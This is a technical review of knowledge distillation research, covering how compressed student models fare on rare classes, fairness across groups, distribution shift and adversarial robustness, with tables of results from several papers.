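The loss is an average over all training examples, so a case that occurs once in 10,000 examples carries a ten-thousandth of the weight. A large model may have room to learn both common and rare cases. If a small model doesn't, minimizing the average loss favors the common ones.

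Suppose a student model has capacity left to learn one more thing, and one of its 10,000 training pictures shows an overturned lorry.

| Use of the remaining capacity | Probability of the right answer | Loss saved per picture | Pictures | Average loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the overturned lorry | 0.7% → 90.5% | 4.9 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Improve slightly on the rest | 90.5% → 90.6% | 0.0011 | 9,999 | 0.0011 |

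The second option reduces the loss more than twice as much, so training favors a tiny improvement on ordinary pictures over recognizing the lorry at all. The loss doesn't account for the harm a collision would cause. If engineers gave the lorry picture three times its normal weight, learning it would become the better option, but they would have to know in advance which pictures need the extra weight.

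Real training is less clear-cut, but something similar happens in recommender systems. In *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, Chen and Li (2026) took models that describe each user and each item with 300 numbers and calculated the closest approximation that uses only 40. On the MovieLens-20M film ratings, the smaller version kept 94.6% of the original's overall ranking quality but only 25.3% of its recall for rare films. Recall here is the share of relevant rare films placed in a user's top 20, and rare films are the 80% with the fewest interactions in the training data. The smaller version came directly from the original's scores, without further training, so the loss is due to reduced capacity alone.

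The teacher could make the student better or worse at rare cases. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, the student learned from soft targets to recognize most 3s without ever seeing one. But if the teacher is bad at rare cases, its targets may teach the student its mistakes.

### Better on average, worse on the hardest classes

The best-known test, *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021), compared distilled image classifiers with students of the same design trained without distillation. It began with self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same size. With ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, and the ImageNet photographs, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy also fell for larger groups of the worst classes, up to about 40 of the 1,000.

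They found the same pattern with other sizes of teacher and student:

| Teacher's layers | Student's layers | Change in average accuracy | Change on the ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 34 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| 50 | 18 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 34 | 34 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| 34 | 18 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| 18 | 18 | −0.1 | −3.8 |

These figures describe hard classes rather than rare ones, because ImageNet has about the same number of pictures in every class. Each model also has its own ten worst classes, which may differ before and after distillation. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 pictures per class, so 2.6 points on ten classes is only about 13 pictures. One result like that could be luck. Six in the same direction are more convincing, although pairs with the same student share an undistilled baseline. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.9 and gave the teacher's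 probabilities only 20% of the weight, so the size of the effect may differ under more usual settings.

Lukasik and colleagues tested the effect of rarity directly with long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. They removed training pictures from CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10, until the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. The table shows accuracy without and with self-distillation.

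| Training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% → 94.5% | 86.0% → 86.9% (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 76.0% → 77.9% | 60.3% → 64.7% (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% → 75.2% | 52.1% → 54.7% (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 43.2% → 45.4% | 2.3% → 0.9% (worst ten) |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 45.4% → 46.0% | 1.4% → 1.1% (worst hundred) |

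Rarity alone doesn't predict harm. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the hardest class gained more than twice as much from distillation as the average. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a model can learn some classes from a few examples, and a teacher can help with these as it does with any other class.

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, distillation removed more than half of the student's few correct answers on its worst ten classes, a drop of less than two percentage points. The missing training examples lowered accuracy far more. An undistilled student got 52.1% right on its worst ten classes with the full training data, but only 2.3% with the long-tailed data. An engineer in this position would probably gain more from collecting examples of rare cases than from changing the distillation method.

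### When the teacher is confidently wrong

The distilled and undistilled students are the same size in these tests, so limited capacity can't by itself explain the difference between them. Lukasik and colleagues looked for the cause in the teacher. They sorted the 100 classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 by the teacher's accuracy, split them into ten groups and calculated the teacher's margin on test pictures, which is the probability it assigned to the right answer minus the highest probability it assigned to any wrong answer. The average margin was negative in five of the ten groups, so the teacher typically gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. In those groups, the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

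A teacher's wrong prediction can easily outweigh a correct label. Suppose a teacher is given an image of an overturned lorry and assigns "bridge" a probability of 0.8 and "lorry" only 0.2. If the true label has a weight of 0.1 in the student's loss, the combined target for "lorry" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 (ignoring temperature). The target for "bridge" is 0.72, so the student learns to predict "bridge". Without distillation, the student's target for "lorry" would be 1.

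On CIFAR-100, the student can't have learned many errors directly from the teacher's labels, because both trained on the same pictures and, as Lukasik and colleagues point out, a large teacher gets nearly all its own training pictures right. The student more likely picked up the teacher's way of handling new pictures, including its mistakes. If the teacher in a driving system labels new recordings, its errors would go directly into the student's training targets.

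Copying alone doesn't explain the self-distillation results either. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on ordinary labels, should have about the same weak classes as an undistilled student. If the distilled student does worse than both on those classes, it must also be amplifying the teacher's errors. Repeated distillation also suggests amplification. When each student became the teacher for the next one, accuracy on the ten worst classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 fell from 3.0% without distillation to 0.9% after one round and zero after two. Average accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

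### Students inherit their teachers' weak spots

The same problem can affect groups of people. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a student to classify faces as male or female, on pictures chosen so that it was about equally accurate for seven racial groups. They then gave it a teacher that was more accurate on average but relatively poor on one group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but that group gained less than the others, so the student became less fair.

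What the small model inherits can also help a rare group. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) measured the gap between groups with the equalized odds difference. For a model that detects smiles, this measure compares how often the model detects real smiles in each group and how often it detects smiles that aren't there, then takes the larger difference. In the smile data, only 22% of the training pictures showed people labeled "not young". The table shows the gap in percentage points for three comparisons.

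| Task and groups | Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled, temperature 1 | Distilled, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The "high" temperature is 10 for smiles and 9 for toxic posts. In all three comparisons, the teacher was fairer than the undistilled student, and distillation brought the student's fairness closer to the teacher's. The trend no longer held at temperatures of 20 or more, because the teacher's probabilities became almost uniform.

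Mohammadshahi and Ioannou saw the same movement towards the teacher in ordinary image classification. They counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. At a temperature of 2, an 18-layer distilled student differed significantly from an undistilled student in 77 of the 1,000 classes and from its 50-layer teacher in 314. At a temperature of 10, it differed from the undistilled student in 408 classes and from the teacher in 86. The changes went in both directions, so not all 408 classes got worse. The test also has a 5% false alarm rate for each class, so it would flag about 50 classes even if nothing had changed. But 408 is far more than that, even though the distilled student's average accuracy was only about two points higher than the undistilled student's.

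These results suggest that a teacher's accuracy on rare cases matters more than its average accuracy. A teacher that recognises overturned lorries well can probably help the student recognise them, but one that confuses them with bridges can make the student worse at it.

Results for small groups can mislead in either direction, though. In another of Lukasik and colleagues' experiments, a single decision tree (the student) learned from a teacher made of 500 trees to predict whether people earned at least $50,000. The student's accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers, rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. Among Asian and Pacific Islander men, it rose by 19.6 points for high earners but fell by 5.9 points for low earners, because the student predicted "high income" more often. Among high-earning American Indian women, accuracy fell by 66.7 points, which could reflect as few as two people out of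 three.

### Repairs and what they cost

If the harm comes from a bad teacher, one repair is to give the teacher less weight on the classes it handles badly. Lukasik and colleagues' first method, AdaAlpha, sets a separate weight for each class. The weight is the teacher's average probability for the right answer minus its average probability per wrong answer, measured on labeled pictures held back from training. With 100 classes, a class where the teacher gives the right answer an average probability of 90% gets a weight of about 0.90. A class where that average is only 15% gets about 0.14, so the student learns it mostly from the true labels. If the result is negative, the student learns that class only from the true labels.

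On long-tailed CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% with ordinary distillation to 4.2%, and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 22.0% to 23.2%, close to the 23.6% of a student trained without distillation, and did so without lowering the average. But it lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points on ordinary CIFAR-10, and it did not improve accuracy on the worst hundred classes of long-tailed ImageNet.

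AdaAlpha's main drawback is that it needs held-back labelled examples of every class. The rarest class in long-tailed CIFAR-100 has about five training pictures, so that class's weight may depend on two or three of them. This was a bigger problem for the second method, AdaMargin, which adds a larger penalty when the student mistakes a class the teacher finds hard for one the teacher finds easy. AdaMargin gave the best results on long-tailed CIFAR-10, but training became unstable on the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

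A more direct approach is to train for the worst class instead of the average. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, gave each class a weight that changes during training:

1. The student trains for a few steps with the current weights.
2. The researchers measure its loss R on each class, using held-back pictures.
3. They multiply each class's weight by exp(γR), where γ is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
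4. The process repeats.

Suppose two classes start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.5. If γ is 0.1 and the losses don't change, the harder class has about 4.5 times the weight of the easier one after ten rounds.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the teacher, the student or both, and also tried a milder version that gives every class equal weight. The table shows accuracy on the worst class after self-distillation, with average accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

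| Training data | Undistilled student | Ordinary distillation | Best combination for the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% (93.7%) | 87.7% (94.3%) | 90.9% (92.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% (72.4%) | 43.8% (74.6%) | 45.3% (73.7%) |
| TinyImageNet | 10.8% (58.6%) | 4.2% (59.7%) | 17.8% (47.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 57.3% (76.3%) | 36.7% (69.5%) | 75.6% (80.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 0.0% (43.3%) | 0.0% (43.9%) | 13.2% (31.9%) |

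The loss in average accuracy varies a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the student gained 3.3 points on its worst class and lost 1.8 on average, compared with ordinary distillation. On TinyImageNet and long-tailed CIFAR-100, the average fell by about 12 points, which few developers would accept unless the worst class were very important. The milder version can be a better tradeoff. Applied to the student alone, it raised the average on long-tailed CIFAR-100 from 43.9% to 50.4%, though the worst class reached only 4.4%. The last column slightly overstates the benefit because it shows the best of many combinations.

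Making the teacher more accurate on its worst class did not reliably make the student more accurate on its own. On CIFAR-10, a teacher trained for the worst class had a worst-class accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary teacher. Yet when the student was also trained for the worst class, it reached 85.1% with the specially trained teacher and 90.9% with the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues' theory suggests this may be because this kind of training needs the teacher's probabilities to be well calibrated within each class, which is possible even if the teacher isn't especially accurate on the worst one.

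Two results in the table conflict. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary distillation cut worst-class accuracy by more than 20 points, while Lukasik and colleagues found a gain of 4.4 points. Both teams used self-distillation with 56-layer networks, and their undistilled students were about equally good. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs with a standard error well below one point. Their student's average accuracy also fell, so something about their training probably made distillation go badly in general. At the least, the effect on hard classes depends on details that a developer might not think to check.

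### Newer tests

Most of these experiments are several years old and use image classifiers much smaller than today's large models. More recently, *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) reports a method that improves both overall and rare-class accuracy when the teacher has learned from long-tailed data. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) again warns that ordinary distillation from such a teacher can further reduce accuracy on rare classes. But close replications of the 2021 experiments are scarce, and the recent evidence is mixed.

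One result that points to harm for rare cases is in an appendix to Yu, Jeong and colleagues' *SiNGER* (2025). They trained small vision transformers, with 5.7 million weights, to copy the internal features of a teacher with 304 million. To test the features, they trained a simple classifier on top of each model to identify species in iNaturalist, a long-tailed collection of nature photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on common species | Accuracy on rare species |
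|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.2% | 61.2% |
| Undistilled student | 48.1% | 32.2% |
| Student distilled with SiNGER | 48.4% | 25.0% |
| Student distilled with FitNet | 44.7% | 26.5% |

The SiNGER student was as accurate as the undistilled student on common species but 7.3 percentage points less accurate on rare ones. That gap is about 130 of the 1,819 test pictures of rare species, too many to be explained by the choice of pictures. The same distillation method had raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.0% to 70.6%, so testing only on that benchmark would have missed the loss on rare species.

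The cause is less clear. Yu and colleagues argue that the student inherited the teacher's uncertainty about rare species. But the teacher's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its answers are, was nearly the same on rare species (6.65) as on common ones (6.63). The students also copied the teacher's features, not its class probabilities. They had no labels during distillation, so they differed from the undistilled student in more than having a teacher.

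Le, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AgriKD*, found no sign of such harm in a model that recognizes leaf diseases. Their student has half a million weights and takes 10 to 12.5 milliseconds per picture on a CPU, compared with 227 for the teacher. Besides accuracy, they measured the macro F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each disease and counts every disease equally, however rare. This score did not rise less than accuracy, as it would have if distillation had helped mainly with common diseases.

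| Crop | Measure | Undistilled student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Accuracy | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| Tomato | Macro F1-score | 81.2% | 90.4% |
| Potato | Accuracy | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| Potato | Macro F1-score | 85.7% | 90.3% |

It rose at least as much in both crops. For potatoes, Le and colleagues had shown the teacher rare classes more often during training, which may have helped the student too. The rarest potato class still makes up about 2% of the pictures, so this is not a strong test of how rare cases fare. An average over seven classes could also hide a loss in one of them.

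Chen and Li's recommender study is the most careful of the recent tests, because they fixed the analysis in advance and used each test set only once. Their distilled students, which describe each user and item with 40 numbers, kept between 56% and 102% of the teacher's recall for rare items. Their method was designed to reduce the bias towards popular items, so ordinary distillation might do worse. The distilled students had better overall ranking quality than undistilled ones everywhere, but better rare-item recall only where the undistilled student was well behind the teacher. On two of the data sets, the undistilled student found more of the relevant rare items than the teacher did. More than half of those it found were items the teacher had missed, so a student that copied the teacher faithfully would have missed them too.

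The researchers also tried storing the teacher's full 300 numbers with only 4 bits each, which takes slightly less memory than the students. This version kept 95 to 103% of the teacher's rare-item recall. But each score takes 7.5 times as much arithmetic as with 40 numbers, so a system limited by time rather than memory may not be able to use it.

### Pruning and quantization

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) covers only pruning and quantization, though people sometimes take it as evidence about distillation. The researchers trained 30 ImageNet models for each level of pruning and, as Mohammadshahi and Ioannou later did, counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

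| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit numbers (two methods) | 76.1% and 76.5% | 144 and 119 |

About 50 classes would again show a difference by chance, so light pruning and 16-bit numbers had little or no uneven effect. Under heavy pruning, some classes clearly did better than the average and others did worse, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

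Hooker and colleagues also picked out the pictures on which most pruned models disagreed with most unpruned ones. These pictures were hard even for the unpruned models, which got only about 40% of a sample right. When 85 people examined such pictures, they judged the official label to be wrong or impossible to confirm in 20% of them, compared with 9% of other pictures. They also found several objects in 59%, compared with 40%. Some of the answers lost to pruning were therefore labels for unclear or mislabelled pictures, and losing those matters much less than failing to recognise a lorry.

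These results still matter for a student that starts as a heavily pruned copy of its teacher, because pruning may have reduced its accuracy on rare classes before distillation begins.

### Language models and driving

We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compares distilled and undistilled models on rare cases, either language models on rare knowledge or driving models on rare road scenes. For language models, the lack of such tests is part of a wider gap in research on rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts that seldom appear in training text and concludes that failures on such facts remain poorly understood and that the usual evaluations hide them.

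The results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models. Students of a language model often train on only the teacher's few most likely tokens, so they would never learn a rare fact from the teacher if it depends on any other token. This seems a plausible way to lose rare knowledge, but it remains to be tested.

In driving, the published comparisons are mostly averages. *RT-VLA*'s student scored as well as its teacher over 220 simulated routes, but that is too few to tell us much about events that occur on one route in a thousand. Counting errors by class, as the image studies do, may not be enough either. Researchers in those studies can measure a rare class and give it extra weight because it has its own label, but an overturned lorry usually has the same label as an upright one. A student could recognize 99% of lorries and still miss nearly all the overturned ones, without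 this showing in its average or worst-class accuracy.

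## Does robustness to changed or hostile inputs degrade more?

Robustness covers two different problems. Distribution shift happens without anybody meaning harm, while an adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, for example by changing the pixels of an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Engineers test for shift by collecting data from a new source. They test for attacks by searching for the most harmful change within a fixed limit, so a student can do well on the first test and fail the second. (Prompts that seek harmful answers are hostile too, but they test a language model's refusals rather than its accuracy.)

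### How far students fall on new text

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled students on four language tasks and then tested each one on data from other sources, called "out of distribution" (OOD) data. They used two teacher-student pairs. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the teacher has 1.5 billion weights and the student 0.5 billion. The DeBERTa-v3 student is much smaller, and they name two different models as its teacher. The table shows each student's score on the original test, then its scores on the two new ones.

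| Task | Original test → new tests | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI → HANS, SNLI | 82.0 → 52.3, 78.3 | 81.9 → 51.7, 78.3 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | SQuAD-v2 → NewsQA, Natural Questions | 70.6 → 39.5, 28.2 | 75.5 → 16.4, 40.9 |
| Find the names in a text | CoNLL-2003 → WNUT-17, OntoNotes | 92.2 → 47.8, 79.0 | 68.3 → 27.5, 54.9 |
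| Tell positive from negative reviews | SST-2 → Yelp, customer reviews | 92.7 → 91.4, 87.3 | 93.5 → 84.7, 74.6 |

The first and last rows give accuracy. The other two give F1-scores, which for question answering measure how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one.

The size of the drop varies widely. The DeBERTa student lost 42 points when the questions came from real Google searches (Natural Questions), but only about one point when the reviews came from Yelp. The drop on sentiment analysis can be larger, though, since the Qwen student lost 9 points on Yelp and 19 on customer reviews.

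HANS shows most clearly what goes wrong, because it tests whether a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that usually gives the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. In MNLI, a sentence often follows from another that shares most of its words, but in HANS it often doesn't. For example, "the driver behind the cyclist braked" doesn't imply "the cyclist braked". Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so both students had learned almost nothing that works without the shortcut.

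None of this shows that distillation made the students less robust, because the new tests may be harder for every model, including the teacher. Kannangara and Dutta write that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger under shift, but readers can't check this because they publish no scores for the teachers or for undistilled students.

### An older test that includes the teacher

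That comparison has been made for an earlier generation of models. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied DistilBERT and MiniLM, two students of the language model BERT. Both have 66 million weights, compared with BERT's 109 million. The researchers also included a model of the same size as the students that had learned from text without a teacher. They trained all four models on each task in the same way and averaged three runs. The table gives the teacher's accuracy and how many percentage points each smaller model fell below it.

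| Test | Teacher's accuracy | DistilBERT | MiniLM | Undistilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| – new test: HANS | 59.8% | 8.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| FEVER (checking facts) | 86.2% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| – new test: symmetric 1 | 58.9% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| – new test: symmetric 2 | 64.5% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| QQP (matching questions) | 90.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| – new test: PAWS, Wikipedia | 48.9% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
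| – new test: PAWS, QQP | 34.7% | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

On the first two tasks, the students lost far more on shifted inputs than on the original test. They lost one or two points on MNLI but more than eight on HANS, so a developer who saw only the MNLI scores would underestimate the loss under shift.

The third task is an exception for DistilBERT, which did about as well as its teacher on both new tests. But the teacher itself did worse than guessing, so it had no robustness for DistilBERT to lose. The PAWS tests contain pairs of questions or sentences that share most of their words, and a model that treats shared words as shared meaning gets many of them wrong.

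Small size or weaker general training explains most of the extra loss, since the undistilled student also lost much more on HANS than on MNLI. Du and colleagues argue that the compression process also plays a significant role, because the distilled students had the larger relative drop on average. The evidence for this is thin. All the small models scored between 51% and 53% on HANS, which is too close to guessing to rank them. The difference on the first symmetric test is clearer, at 1.3 to 2.8 points, but that test has only 712 examples, so 2.8 points is about 20 answers.

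However, the researchers also found that a teacher can improve robustness when it is used for the task itself. DistilBERT and MiniLM had learned from BERT only during general training, not on the specific tasks. When the researchers added a teacher for the task, MiniLM's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.7% on HANS and from 53.4% to 56.5% on the first symmetric test, while its MNLI score stayed at 83.1%.

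They improved this further by making the teacher less confident about easy examples. To find these examples, they pruned BERT to five sizes and measured each version's loss on every training example. If the loss hardly changed, they treated the example as easy and likely to contain a shortcut. They then softened the teacher's probabilities for it, which in MNLI amounted to a temperature of up to 2. MiniLM's accuracy rose to 57.8% on HANS, two points below the teacher, and to 83.7% on MNLI. The method therefore recovered at least some of the lost robustness without making the model larger.

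### Invariance weighting

Kannangara and Dutta also try to keep students from learning shortcuts, but they judge each example by how steady the teacher is. Their method, invariance-weighted distillation, has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training example in several ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For instance, it might turn "the film was absolutely wonderful" into a social media post. The researchers discard rewrites that change the answer.
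2. The teacher answers every version. The average disagreement between pairs of its answers is D, which is zero if the answers are all the same.
3. The example gets a weight of w = exp(−D/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how severely disagreement counts. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 within each batch of training examples.
4. The student trains on all the versions with the usual distillation loss, except that w multiplies the teacher's term: (1 − λ) × CE + λ × w × KL. Here λ sets how much the teacher counts overall.

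With τ = 1, an example with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90 before rescaling and one with D = 0.7 gets 0.50. The student still learns from the second example but relies more on its true label. The idea is that a teacher whose answer changes with the wording is probably responding to the wording.

To separate the effect of the weights from that of the rewritten text, the researchers also trained students on the same rewrites with equal weights. These are the results for the DeBERTa student:

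| Test | Ordinary distillation | Rewrites only | Rewrites and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-v2 (original) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| NewsQA | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| MNLI (original) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

On Natural Questions, the full method gained 23.8 points and the rewrites alone gained 23.7, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Across all 16 new tests, the weights added about 1.6 points on average, mostly for the Qwen student. On Yelp, the rewrites cut that student's accuracy from 84.7% to 77.8%, and the weights raised it to 83.6%. For sentiment analysis, the researchers chose a different τ and measure of disagreement because these gave better results, which may overstate the method's benefit.

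The weights have little effect in most cases because they are nearly equal. The researchers calculated how many equally weighted examples would carry the same information as their weighted ones, and got 95 to 99% of the original number.

The retrained student did better on new questions but lost 19 points on SQuAD-v2. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the rewrites moved the training data away from the original test. The rewrites may also have changed how often the student declines to answer. About half the questions in SQuAD-v2's usual test have no answer in the passage, so a student that never finds an answer would score about 50. Another method Kannangara and Dutta tested scored 49.9 on SQuAD-v2 and only 2.4 on Natural Questions. If the ordinary student declined too often on the new tests and the retrained one answers too readily, part of the apparent gain in robustness is a change in willingness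 to answer. The published scores don't separate greater robustness from greater willingness to answer, and the difference matters a lot for a system that should admit when it doesn't know.

A more basic limit is that the method can't detect when the teacher is consistently wrong. If the teacher relies on a shortcut that survives every rewrite, all its answers agree, D is zero and the example gets full weight. The paper's mathematical guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the effects of shortcuts average out across the versions.

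Additional training data improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy. When the researchers increased the number of original examples from 5,000 to 50,000, the accuracy of the DeBERTa student trained with their method rose from 83.3% to 87.4% on MNLI, the ordinary test, and from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS, the robustness test.

### Pictures in a new style

*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison for images. It covers more than 30 methods, 16 of which are ways of distilling and the rest choices about data or training. The teacher network has 50 layers and the student has 18. In three of the five datasets, the style of the pictures changes between training and testing, for example from photographs and paintings to cartoons. In the other two, the link between a misleading feature and the right answer changes. For instance, ColorMNIST contains colored digits in two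 classes, and the color usually indicates the right class in training but the wrong one in testing.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Teacher | Undistilled student | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome | Style | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| DomainNet | Style | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| CelebA-Blond | Misleading connection | 84.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
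| ColorMNIST | Misleading connection | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% |

Ordinary distillation beat the undistilled student on every dataset and closed about 60% of the average gap with the teacher. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the information in the teacher's soft targets harms the student under shift. The results do show that a student can't inherit robustness its teacher lacks. On ColorMNIST, a model that relied only on color would get about 10% right, and none of the models did much better than that.

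None of the other 15 methods, all more elaborate, had a higher average than ordinary distillation, and three, including the feature-matching method FitNet, did worse than using no teacher. On PACS, copying features from any of the first three groups of layers lowered the student's accuracy from 81.1% to between 72% and 76%, while copying the last group raised it to 82.1%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that early layers respond to details such as texture, which change with the style of the picture.

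The benefit also depended on the student's design. On PACS, distillation raised accuracy by 5.1 points for the 18-layer student but only 0.8 for a 34-layer one, and it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for a small "wide" network. Earlier training on a large set of photographs, an ordinary training choice, mattered far more. Without it, the 18-layer student's accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%.

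Blur, noise and other damage to an image are a milder kind of shift. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) tested six teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100 pictures with 15 types of damage at the highest severity. In all six pairs, ordinary distillation reduced the student's error on the damaged pictures, by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the benchmark's error scale, and improved its accuracy on clean ones. But the comparison has no scores for the teachers on damaged pictures, so it can't show whether their lead over the students is larger there than on clean pictures.

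The choice of teacher mattered here too. When students also learned from a version of the teacher saved early in its training, their error on damaged pictures rose in five of the six pairs. Raza and colleagues argue that networks learn textures and background cues first and rely on them less later. They therefore trained students to imitate the finished teacher and differ from the early version, which gave the lowest error in three of the six pairs.

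### Distillation against attacks

Ordinary training offers little protection against somebody who deliberately searches for a model's mistakes. The usual defense, adversarial training, attacks the model while it is learning. For a picture x with true label y, the loss is

max CE(y, q(x + δ)), taken over every change δ in which no number is larger than ε

Here q(x + δ) stands for the model's probabilities on the altered picture, and ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel. Training adjusts the weights to make this worst case less bad.

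Small models gain less robustness from this than large ones. Adversarial distillation tries to close the gap with the help of a large teacher that has already gone through adversarial training:

1. The computer searches for the small change to a training picture that most increases the student's error.
2. The teacher supplies its probabilities for the picture.
3. Training moves the student's output on the altered picture towards those probabilities.

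Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. They distilled several publicly available teachers into the same 18-layer student on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the teachers, with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The last column shows how far the student's accuracy under a simpler attack fell from its peak by the end of training.

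| Teacher's layers | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student's drop during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points |
| 70 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points |
| 28 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points |
| 34 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The 94-layer and 28-layer teachers are among those whose students, averaged over several distillation methods, were less robust than a student trained without a teacher. Teacher size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the least robust student came from the smallest of these teachers and one of the more robust students came from a 70-layer teacher.

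Both harmful teachers usually stayed almost certain of the right answer when the researchers altered a picture to fool the student, so their soft targets were hardly softer than the true labels. To test whether this confidence caused the harm, the researchers took one of the helpful teachers and gradually mixed the true labels into its probabilities. The student became more unstable under attack as they added more.

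### Pictures the student cannot learn

A follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), explains why a confident teacher does harm. The researchers trained 60 models of each of four designs, using six training methods and ten random starts. For every design, all 60 models failed on some of the same pictures from the 50,000 in the training set, even at the point in training where each model was most robust. The number of these pictures was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, 5,217 for the 18-layer student, and 1,559 for the largest network. Larger networks learned most of the pictures that the small ones couldn't, so the failures are mainly due to network size, not bad pictures or labels.

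Suppose there are two classes and the student can't use the features that make a certain picture recognizable under attack, so it gives the right answer a probability of q = 0.5. If the teacher gives that answer a probability of p, training changes the student's score for it in proportion to q − p.

- A confident teacher has p ≈ 1, so the difference is about −0.5 every time the student sees the picture. The only way left to reduce the loss is to memorize accidental details of that one picture. Those details are useless on new pictures, but an attacker can exploit the student's sensitivity to them.
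- An uncertain teacher has p = 0.5, so the difference is zero and the student has no reason to memorize anything.

Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a simple two-layer student network built so that it cannot use one of two robust features. If the teacher is uncertain about pictures that need the missing feature, the student's error under attack approaches zero on new pictures that contain the other feature. If the teacher is confident about them, the error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the student has learned the feature it needs. A few pictures that need the missing feature are enough to cause this. The confident teacher's soft targets then act almost exactly like true labels, so the student loses the benefit of having a teacher.

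Real networks behaved similarly. The researchers built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable pictures replaced between 0 and 20% of the learnable ones. As that share rose, the student of a confident teacher and a student without a teacher both became less robust on new pictures, while the student of an uncertain teacher stayed about as robust. The uncertain teacher's student also never reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures under attack, which suggests that it did not memorize the unlearnable ones.

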